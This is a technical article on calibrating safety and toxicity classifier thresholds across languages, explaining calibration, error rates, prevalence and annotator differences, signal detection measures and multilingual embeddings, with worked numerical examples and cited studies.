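# Reusing safety classifier thresholds across languages: calibration, errors and recalibration

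## What do a safety classifier's score, threshold and calibration mean?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and scores it for harm, such as toxicity, hate speech or a request for help with something dangerous. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. News sites and social platforms run safety classifiers on comments and posts. Companies that offer chatbots use guard models, which are safety classifiers, usually language models themselves, that check what users send to an AI system and what the system sends back. If a text scores above a chosen threshold, the software blocks it, hides it or passes it to a person. Developers mostly choose this threshold using English text and keep it for every language the classifier accepts, which makes it a shared threshold. The alternative is a per-language threshold, which developers fit separately for each language using data from that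 language.

### From a comment to an action

Perspective is a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will remain in service only until December 31, 2026. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as an example of a comment with a toxicity score of 0.8. Coral, comment software for news sites, relied on Perspective and set its default threshold at the same value. When a comment scores above the threshold, Coral warns the commenter that the text may be toxic and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears as normal. Otherwise, it goes into a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. The score for "You are an idiot" is exactly at the default threshold, so a change of 0.01 would determine whether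 its writer gets a warning.

An encoder classifier computes such a score in a few steps. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, lets the vectors influence one another through many layers, and pools the result into a single vector $h$ for the whole text. A linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. The sum is the raw score, or logit, $z = w \cdot h + b$, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

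$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built a similar guard with 395 million parameters. It applies three linear layers to the same pooled vector, one each to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the AI system complied, and whether its response is harmful.

Because the sigmoid always rises, a threshold $\tau$ on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ on the logit. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this conversion in its analysis of guard classifiers. A probability threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39. If a comment scores 0.8, adding 1 to its logit raises the score to 0.92, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 0.60.

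A guard model made from a language model has no separate output for harm. It generates text, which means that at each step it gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and its developers train it to begin its answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logits of those two tokens at the first position and normalise over the pair:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

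This equals $\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$, the same sigmoid as before, applied to the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1.4 gives a score of 0.80. The normalisation discards the probability of all other tokens. This is harmless if the model nearly always starts with one of the two labels, but less safe if it sometimes starts with a variant. *Granite Guardian* (2024), whose labels are "Yes" and "No", partly addresses this by adding up, for each label, the probabilities of all likely first tokens that contain the word, regardless of capitals and spaces.

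Some guard models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and changing the threshold may then have little effect. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 on a guard like that changes almost none of its verdicts.

### Errors at a threshold

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Its recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags; the rest are misses. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. The balance between false positives and misses varies widely among guard models in use. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several on the same items. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones and missed 50.2% of the harmful ones, while WildGuard 7B flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. Operators who worry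 about blocking ordinary users often set a low limit on the false positive rate first and accept the recall that results. At a limit of 1%, the reasoning guard with the polarised scores kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Moderators, though, mostly feel a different number. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, in other words how much of the queue was worth reading. It depends on the classifier and also on prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful. Writing $\pi$ for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate:

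$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) report a prevalence of about 2.5% in a large set of comments from news sites and 9.6% in a set of Wikipedia discussion comments. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on each set.

| Per 10,000 comments | News sites (2.5% toxic) | Wikipedia (9.6% toxic) |
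|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 250 | 960 |
| Toxic and flagged | 200 | 768 |
| Harmless and flagged | 488 | 452 |
| Precision | 29% | 63% |

The classifier makes errors at identical rates in the two places, and yet on the news sites seven flags in ten are false alarms.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when each score equals the fraction of texts with that score that are harmful. For example, 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are harmful. In symbols, $P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$ for every score $s$. Calibration describes scores over a collection of texts, not the score of a single text, and a classifier calibrated on one collection may not be calibrated on another.

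Not everyone reads a toxicity score this way. Perspective's documentation treats the score as a share of readers, explaining that 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, treated the same score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Perspective's scores had gone through isotonic regression (a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies). In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their tests because they thought the scores of such closed models couldn't simply be read as probabilities. The first two readings agree if "harmful" means that a randomly chosen reader would object, but they differ when the label is a majority vote.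 If 8 in 10 readers object to a comment, a large panel will vote it toxic nearly every time, so 0.8 is too low as the probability of a toxic label.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It works with the classifier's answer (harmful or harmless) and its confidence in that answer, which for two classes is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. One sorts the $N$ test texts into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and computes

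$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of texts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of right answers among them and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. Say 600 of 1,000 texts fall in a bin with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 in a bin with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.68. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.038$, or 3.8%. Liu and colleagues applied this measure to nine guard models, which tended to be overconfident.

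A low ECE is weak evidence that the harm scores near a particular threshold are right, because ECE groups confident "harmful" answers with confident "harmless" ones. Suppose 100 texts have a harm score of 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 have a harm score of 0.1 and none are harmful. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 for all 200 texts, and it is right on 180 of them, or 90%. The ECE is therefore zero, even though only 80% of the texts scored 0.9 are harmful.

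AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks texts, not how well it is calibrated. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5 on average. If every score is squared, the order of the texts and the AUROC stay the same, but a comment that scored 0.8 now scores 0.64 and no longer clears a threshold of 0.7. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the real case of naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank examples correctly but produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A classifier can also be calibrated without ranking well. If 2.5% of comments on news sites are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment a score of 0.025 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate toxic comments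 from the rest. A high AUROC is good reason to think that a useful threshold exists, but it doesn't show where that threshold is.

### The threshold that costs imply

If the scores are calibrated, the costs of the two errors settle the threshold. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a harmless text and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a harmful one, and let right decisions cost nothing (Elkan's version allows for costs there too). A text is harmful with probability $p$. Flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and leaving it alone costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

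$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. At $p = 0.2$, the expected loss is the same whether the text is left up ($0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$) or blocked ($0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$). Above 0.2, blocking has the lower expected loss, even when the text is probably harmless. The formula doesn't include prevalence because a calibrated $p$ already accounts for it.

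One can also use the formula in reverse, to find how much worse one error must be than the other to justify a given threshold. Coral's default of 0.8 makes sense if wrongly holding a comment is four times as bad as letting a toxic one through. That seems a lot when a false alarm leads to a warning and a quick check by a moderator, unless moderators are very scarce. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for prompts, blocks from 0.25 upwards, which would fit a miss being three times as bad as a wrong block, though its developers chose the number by its performance on validation data and not from stated weights for the two errors. Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and let the administrator choose.

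The rule needs scores to be calibrated only near the threshold. If the scores rank texts well but are not probabilities even there, Elkan advises finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. That score can vary widely. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each guard and each category of harm, and the thresholds for a single guard's checks on responses range from 10% to 99%. Some of that spread may reflect different priorities for different harms, but a score of 50% from such a guard still leads to different actions in different categories.

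### Blocking thresholds and confidence thresholds

The thresholds discussed so far are blocking thresholds: the software blocks, hides or flags a text if its harm score is above the threshold. A confidence threshold applies instead to the probability of the classifier's top answer, whatever that answer is. If that probability is below the threshold, the system defers to a person. For example, a text with a harm score of 0.03 has a 0.97 probability of being harmless, so a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 publishes it without review. A text with a harm score of 0.6 is above a blocking threshold of 0.5, but the confidence is only 0.6, so the system with the confidence threshold would ask a person first. With two classes, a confidence threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to two thresholds on the harm score, at 0.1 and 0.9, with people reviewing the texts that score between them.

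A system can use both the harm score and the model's uncertainty. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its harm score reaches 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if the top answer has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. Perspective's guidance (in a copy kept by modsys) described both approaches for human review. A site with few moderators might hold only comments that score 0.9 or above, while a publisher with a large team might spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Kivlichan and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, sending moderators either the comments with the highest toxicity scores or those with the highest uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5. Review by uncertainty gave better results for the model and moderators combined.

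*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures for confidence thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system handles without deferring, and selective error is the error rate among those inputs. Na's image-and-text guard ResponseGuard has an error rate of 17.2% if it handles every case. If it defers the least confident half to people, coverage is 50% and selective error falls to 5.5%, but people then check many answers that were already correct. Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all cases in that group as accuracy minus coverage × (1 − selective error), which here is $0.828 - 0.5 \times 0.945$, or about 36%.

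The distinction matters because the largest multilingual studies measure confidence thresholds. They test decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each option of a fixed question, such as which of 59 things a user wants an assistant to do. Yao and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.9 to the top option's probability in 51 languages. In *XDecideBench*, whose benchmark spans 122 languages, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fit a threshold on English that allows 5% errors. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English; content safety is one of their seven groups of tasks. Their AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas the AUROC described above measures how well a score separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

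Such results are only indirect evidence about blocking. Selective error counts wrong blocks and misses equally, so when harm is rare, it can be low even if a system misses most harmful content. On news comments with a harm prevalence of 2.5%, a system that confidently passes every comment has a selective error of 2.5%. It meets a 5% error target even though its recall is zero.

### When the text is in another language

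The cost rule carries over from English to another language only if texts scoring at the threshold are harmful as often as English texts with that score. Suppose a team sets the cost of a wrong block at 1 and a miss at 4, and so blocks above 0.2 with a classifier calibrated on English. If only 8% of texts scoring just above 0.2 in another language are harmful, leaving one up costs about 0.32 on average and blocking it costs 0.92, so the team is blocking texts it should publish. Conversely, if texts scoring 0.1 in that language are harmful 40% of the time, leaving one up costs 1.6 on average and blocking it costs 0.6, but the team publishes them all. In either case, the classifier might rank texts in that language as well as it ranks English ones, with the same AUROC, and the team would need labelled texts from the language to find the mismatch.

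## What can change in the scores when the language changes?

A threshold that works in English can fail in another language for several reasons, and changing the threshold corrects only some of these problems. The scores may all shift up or down, spread out or bunch together. The scores of harmful and harmless texts may overlap more. Harmful texts may be rarer or more common than in English, even if the scores behave the same way. Annotators who speak the language may also label different texts as harmful.

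A made-up classifier illustrates these differences. In English, its logits are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless texts and 3 for harmful texts. The threshold is a logit of 2. This is two standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the false positive rate is 2.3%, and one standard deviation below the harmful mean, so recall is 84%. The table changes one thing at a time and gives the rates at the English threshold, then at a new one. Prevalence is 5% except in the last two rows.

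| In the other language | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 66% |
| All logits are 1 lower | 2 | 0.1% | 50% | 95% |
| All logits are 1 lower | 1 | 2.3% | 84% | 66% |
| All logits are halved | 2 | 0.003% | 16% | over 99% |
| All logits are halved | 1 | 2.3% | 84% | 66% |
| Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 31% | 42% |
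| Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 13% |
| Prevalence is 0.5% | 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
| Prevalence is 0.5% | 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 65% |

### All scores move up or down

If every logit falls by 1, the classifier misses half of the harmful texts at the old threshold of 2. Precision rises to 95%, so moderators who see only the flagged texts may think the classifier works better than in English. Lowering the threshold to 1 restores both rates exactly, because the threshold is then in the same position relative to the two means as it was in English.

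If every logit instead rises by 1, recall rises to 98%, but the false positive rate rises to 16% and precision falls to 24%. This could happen if a guard model treats a non-Latin script as a sign of harm and raises the score of every text written in it. A threshold of 3 would reverse these changes.

### Scores stretch or bunch

Halving every logit puts the means at 0 and 1.5 and the standard deviations at 0.5. Recall at the old threshold drops to 16%, and a threshold of 1 again restores the English rates. In general, if each text's score changes from $z$ in English to $az + b$ in the other language, with $a > 0$, then moving the threshold from $\tau$ to $a\tau + b$ gives the same errors as in English.

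When logits are halved, a single offset cannot correct two different thresholds, because an English threshold of 2 has to fall by 1 and an English threshold of 3 has to fall by 1.5. On the probability scale, the three presets that Wang and Li offer (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) would become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so a team that tested only the 0.5 preset would not detect the change.

Different languages can need very different thresholds. Yao and colleagues found that the confidence threshold needed to hold errors to 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, compared with 0.52 for English. That range alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because a shift in the scores, a change in their scale and greater overlap can all move the threshold.

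### Harmful and harmless texts overlap more

Suppose the harmless logits stay the same but the harmful mean falls to 1.5, perhaps because the classifier has seen few of the language's slurs. At the English threshold, the false positive rate is still 2.3%, but recall is 31%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings recall back to 84%, but the classifier then flags 31% of harmless texts. No threshold gives both English rates, because the two means are now only 1.5 standard deviations apart. The team may still want to change the threshold to trade one kind of error for the other, but it would need a better classifier to restore both rates.

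### Harm is rarer or more common

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while the texts within each class look the same. Only precision then changes, as it did between the news and Wikipedia comments. For the made-up classifier, precision falls from 66% to 16% when prevalence falls from 5% to 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 3 brings precision back to 65% but lowers recall by 34 points.

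In real data, prevalence differs widely between languages. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages. By Twitter's definition, 0.60% of the French tweets were hateful, compared with 0.19% of the English ones and 0.11% of the Portuguese ones, though the Portuguese figure is based on only 32 hateful tweets. With the same error rates in all three languages, the made-up classifier would have a precision of 18% in French, 7% in English and 4% in Portuguese.

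A change in prevalence also spoils calibration. As *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains, even an ideal classifier needs a correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. For the two normal distributions in the example, the probability $p$ that a text with logit $z$ is harmful satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 3z - 4.5 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

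where $\pi$ is prevalence. At a logit of 2, $p$ is 19% if prevalence is 5%, and 2% if prevalence is 0.5%. A team that considers a miss four times as bad as a wrong block should flag texts when $p$ is above 20%, so a threshold of 2 suits it almost perfectly at the higher prevalence. At the lower one, the same costs imply a threshold of 2.8, with 58% recall and 53% precision. The team should therefore move its threshold even though the classifier separates the texts as well as ever.

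### Annotators draw the line elsewhere

Sometimes the labels change while the scores stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this concept shift and gives the example of moving the cut-off above which a case counts as positive.

At the English rates, the classifier flags 637 of 10,000 texts: 421 of the 500 harmful ones and 216 of the 9,500 harmless ones. Suppose annotators in another language also consider 200 borderline texts harmful, of which the classifier flags 80. The same 637 flags now include 501 harmful texts. Precision rises from 66% to 79%, while recall falls from 84% to 72% because 700 texts now count as harmful. More tolerant annotators would lower precision and raise recall.

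Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, measured how much judgements of what is hateful differ between countries. They translated 300 memes into five languages. For each language, at least five native speakers from a single country judged every meme. Annotators in the United States called 51% of the memes hateful, and those in China 63%. One caption referred to arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne, where people had filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, after New Year's Eve in 2015. Only the annotators in Germany judged that meme hateful.

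Changing the threshold can't bring a classifier into line with annotators who would rank the texts in a different order. Indian annotators called 60% of the memes hateful, about 9 points more than American annotators did. If the Indian annotators had simply been stricter on the same scale, the two groups would have agreed on about 91% of the memes, and a lower threshold would have worked. They agreed on 67%, which implies that about 21% of the memes were hateful only to the Indian annotators and 12% only to the American ones. Some of this disagreement is noise, since random groups of annotators drawn from all five countries agreed on just 79%, but the American and Indian labels differed by far more than chance would explain. When Bui and colleagues asked people with ties to both countries to explain the disagreements, about 85% of the reasons were cultural, such as different social norms,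 and only 5% were language errors.

Judgments of what counts as hate speech can differ between cultures even within one language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compares the labels that annotators from several countries gave the same English posts, and finds significantly lower agreement between culturally distant countries than between random groups of annotators. Applying one threshold to all English posts therefore already hides some of this disagreement.

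The definition of harm also affects measured prevalence. *HateDay* (2024) reports that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, four times the 0.25% that Tonneau and colleagues found. Much of the gap is probably due to the definitions. *HateDay* includes hate against political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the German total, whereas Tonneau and colleagues applied Twitter's policy on protected groups.

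### Which measurements tell the changes apart

Labelled texts in the new language give a team its recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ at the old threshold. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, turns them into two more useful numbers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to chatbots' refusals of safe and unsafe requests:

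$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(R) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, $d'$ is the distance between the harmful and harmless means, and $c$ is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint. In English, the made-up classifier has $d' = 3$ and $c = 0.5$. If all logits fall by 1, $d'$ stays at 3 and $c$ rises to 1.5. If only the harmful mean falls, to 1.5, then $d'$ halves and $c$ rises to 1.25. Because $c$ rises in both cases, a higher $c$ does not show that a new threshold will solve the problem. That depends on whether $d'$ has fallen. AUROC also measures how well the scores separate the two classes, but without assuming normal distributions. It stays at 0.98 when all logits shift and falls to 0.86 when only the harmful mean falls.

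*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own guard model, gives both error rates for groups of languages. The last two columns here apply the formulas above to the results for the smaller version of the model.

| Language group | False positive rate | Missed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 3.5 | −0.99 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 3.3 | −0.67 |
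| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 3.0 | −0.72 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 2.8 | −0.66 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 1.1 | −1.03 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 1.0 | −0.84 |

In the European and Semitic group, false positives are rarer than in English and misses are more common, which looks like a small downward shift in scores. The Indic group has more of both errors, with almost the same $c$ as English but less than a third of its $d'$. If the developers raised the Indic threshold until the false positive rate matched the English 22.1%, recall would fall from 94% to about 63%, assuming normal distributions. They attribute the Indic errors to limited training data and propose adding more and cleaner harmless examples near the boundary. The exact values of $d'$ are somewhat uncertain, because a miss rate as low as 0.3% is hard to measure and each group pools several languages.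 If the scores of those languages have shifted by different amounts, pooling them exaggerates the overlap between harmful and harmless scores.

A small test set may not show whether a change of language has shifted all the scores or only those of one class. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 179 emails, nine of them phishing, in English and in translation. The model wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla, and its precision fell from 66.7% to 14.8%. These figures imply that it caught eight of the nine phishing emails in English and all nine in Bangla. An upward shift in all the scores would produce that pattern. But if the model still had an eight-in-nine chance of catching each phishing email, it would catch all nine about 35% of the time. The scores of the legitimate emails alone may therefore have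 moved towards those of the phishing emails, in which case no threshold would restore the English performance.

Shifted scores and bunched scores both leave $d'$ unchanged, so a team needs error rates at a second threshold to tell them apart. In the example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 moves $\Phi^{-1}(F)$ from −2 to −3 if all logits are 1 lower, and from −2 to −4 if they are halved. A team that can see the scores can compare their standard deviations between languages instead.

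AUROC can also compare scores across languages. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) uses it to compare identity groups, by computing how often a harmful comment from the rest of the data outscores a harmless one about the group. In one illustration, a large upward shift in the group's scores leaves the AUROC within the group at 1.0 but lowers the AUROC across groups to 0.76. The equivalent test for languages would compute how often harmful English texts outscore harmless texts in the other language.

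None of these figures measures prevalence. To estimate it, a team needs labels for a random sample of ordinary texts, including those the classifier didn't flag. To find out whether annotators use a different standard for what counts as unsafe, the team needs native speakers to label parallel items without seeing the English labels. Copying the English labels onto translations would hide any disagreement. A low AUROC against local labels may mean that the classifier handles the language badly, or that the local annotators disagree with the people who labelled its training data.

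### Effects of a language and effects of a prompt

A change of language can shift some texts' scores more than others. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used chatbots' responses to harmful requests to separate a language's overall effect from its effects on particular prompts. They tested 61 model configurations (16 models, most with several sampling settings) on 315 prompts in ten languages, collecting ten responses to each prompt in each language from each configuration. GPT-5.2 labelled the 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe.

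They then fitted an item response model, a tool from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + g_{iL})]\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the configuration's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how far its safety in language $L$ departs from that level. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$. The language adds $\gamma_L$ to the difficulty of every prompt, and $g_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ describes how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. To distinguish $\gamma_L$ from $g_{iL}$, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and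 held their $g_{iL}$ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most $g_{iL}$ values toward zero but lets a few stay large.

The language-wide effects had a magnitude of at most about 0.7. The prompt-specific gaps had a median magnitude of 0.46, and a few were far larger. For a prompt with average $\alpha_i$, an effect of 0.7 changes the log-odds of a safe response by about 1.9, and a gap of 0.46 changes them by about 1.3. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in the gaps, so a separate offset for each harm category in each language would remove little of it. Some of the largest gaps came from faulty test items. For example, a request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall.

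The direction of the language effect also depended on the model. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. An offset that improves one model could therefore make another worse.

If classifier scores have a similar structure, a single offset per language corrects the average shift but not the variation from text to text. Suppose the logits of the made-up classifier are 1 lower on average in another language, and each text's logit also moves by a random amount with standard deviation 1. Adding 1 restores both means to their English values, but the scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.41. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, recall is 55%, compared with 84% in English. Shifts that vary from text to text therefore make the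 scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap more, and a new threshold can't undo that.

The size of that effect in real classifiers is still unknown, because Zhang and colleagues measured how chatbots respond, not how classifiers score. All their prompts were also meant to be harmful, so the results give no false positive rate. A chatbot that refuses more often in Bengali might be better at recognising harmful requests in that language, or it might also refuse harmless ones more often. To learn how much a single offset can correct, a team would have to fit the same kind of statistical model to its own classifier's logits, using parallel items that include harmless texts.

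## Do multilingual embeddings place harmful text alike in every language?

Multilingual models give a text and its translations roughly similar embeddings, so a classifier trained on English to detect harm can usually rank texts in other languages by harmfulness. But the embeddings often differ enough that a threshold fitted on English produces different error rates in those languages.

An embedding is the vector that a model computes to represent a text. For example, an encoder classifier computes its logit from a pooled vector $h$, as $z = w \cdot h + b$. If the Swahili translation of an English threat had the same vector as the original, it would get the same score, and the classifier would need no Swahili training data.

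### How translations come to lie close together

One way to get such vectors is to train on translations. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, used a single encoder for all languages, with a shared vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces and no input indicating the language. The encoder turned each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder was trained to produce the translation from that vector and a code for the output language. Since the decoder did not receive the original sentence, the vector had to carry the meaning in a form that worked for every output language. After training, they kept only the encoder. *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019) describes a more direct method of training the encoder, to score a true translation above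 other candidate sentences by a set margin.

Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two widely used general encoders, were trained mostly to predict hidden words in text from around 100 languages, without paired translations. Their vectors partly align across languages but also strongly reflect which language the text is in. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's language from its vector, out of 73 languages, and it was right about 95% of the time with either encoder.

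Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high cosine between translations doesn't guarantee similar harm scores. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and a translation has a cosine of 0.95 with its English original. They are then $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.32, apart. If the classifier's weight vector $w$ has length 10, the logits differ most, by about 3.2, when the displacement between the two vectors is parallel to $w$, and don't differ at all when it is perpendicular. A displacement in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions would typically change the logit by only about 0.1.

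A search for the translation would succeed in all three cases if no other sentence was closer, so good results on translation search are weak evidence that a harm threshold will carry over to another language. If every text in a language has the same displacement $d$, every logit changes by $w \cdot d$, which a new threshold can correct. Displacements that differ from text to text need a better encoder or classifier.

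### A toxicity classifier trained on two languages

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested how well a classifier built on shared embeddings works in languages it wasn't trained on. They put a small network of about 600,000 parameters on top of SONAR, a family of encoders that maps speech and text in many languages into one space. They trained one version on English and Spanish only, and another that also used training data from 28 further languages. Native-level speakers had labelled short speech clips in each language. The results below are for transcripts of those clips. The recall column is for the version trained on English and Spanish only, at the precision shown beside it.

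| Language | Toxic share of test clips | AUROC, English and Spanish training | AUROC, all languages | Required precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 12% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 30% | 94% |
| Bengali | 2.6% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 30% | 3% |
| German | 24% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 43% | 99% |
| Swahili | 6% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 10% | 6% |
| Italian | 14% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 30% | 18% |

Across the 28 languages, the AUROC averaged 0.78 without local training data and 0.80 with it. *Seamless* (2023), which includes an earlier version of the work, reported that going without local data lowered AUROC by 4% over 19 languages. Both results suggest that the ranking mostly holds up in new languages. Closeness to the training languages doesn't explain the exceptions. Italian is much closer to Spanish than Finnish is, but it had the worst result of the 28. The Italian clips may be hard to judge, because Detoxify,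 a toxicity classifier that supports Italian, reached only 0.62 on the same test set.

The differences in recall mostly reflect how common toxic clips are in each language, rather than badly placed vectors. German and Bengali have almost the same AUROC, yet recall is 99% in German and 3% in Bengali. Nearly a quarter of the German clips are toxic, so flagging every clip would give a precision of 24%, not far below the target of 43%. Flagging every Bengali clip would give only 2.6%, and the target is more than eleven times that. The Bengali test set also has only 38 toxic clips.

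Costa-jussà and colleagues chose a separate threshold in each language to hold precision at a target, so their results show how well the classifier ranks toxic clips but not how an English threshold would perform in other languages. The results for English also can't be compared directly with those for the other languages. The version trained on all languages had an AUROC of 0.75 in English, below the 28-language average, probably because the researchers picked the English clips by a different method.

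### Why one cosine threshold failed for matching sentences

People who build translation systems ran into the threshold problem years earlier. To find the millions of translated sentence pairs they needed, they embedded large collections of text in two languages, paired each sentence with its nearest neighbour in the other language, and kept the pairs whose cosine similarity was above a threshold.

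Artetxe and Schwenk give two French sentences that show the flaw in using a single cosine threshold. The first lists farm products such as tea, rice, sugar and camphor. Its nearest English sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.818 but is not a translation, since it lists wheat, potatoes and cotton. The second says that in the present context one can safely ignore something. Its nearest English sentence is a correct translation but has a cosine similarity of only 0.737. Any threshold low enough to keep the correct pair also keeps the wrong one.

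The neighbours further down the list make the difference clear. For the farm sentence, the next three English candidates score 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, so the best one hardly stands out. For the other, they score 0.499, 0.498 and 0.488. Artetxe and Schwenk therefore divided each pair's cosine by the average cosine between the two sentences and their $k$ nearest neighbours in the other language:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[m(x) + m(y)\bigr]}$$

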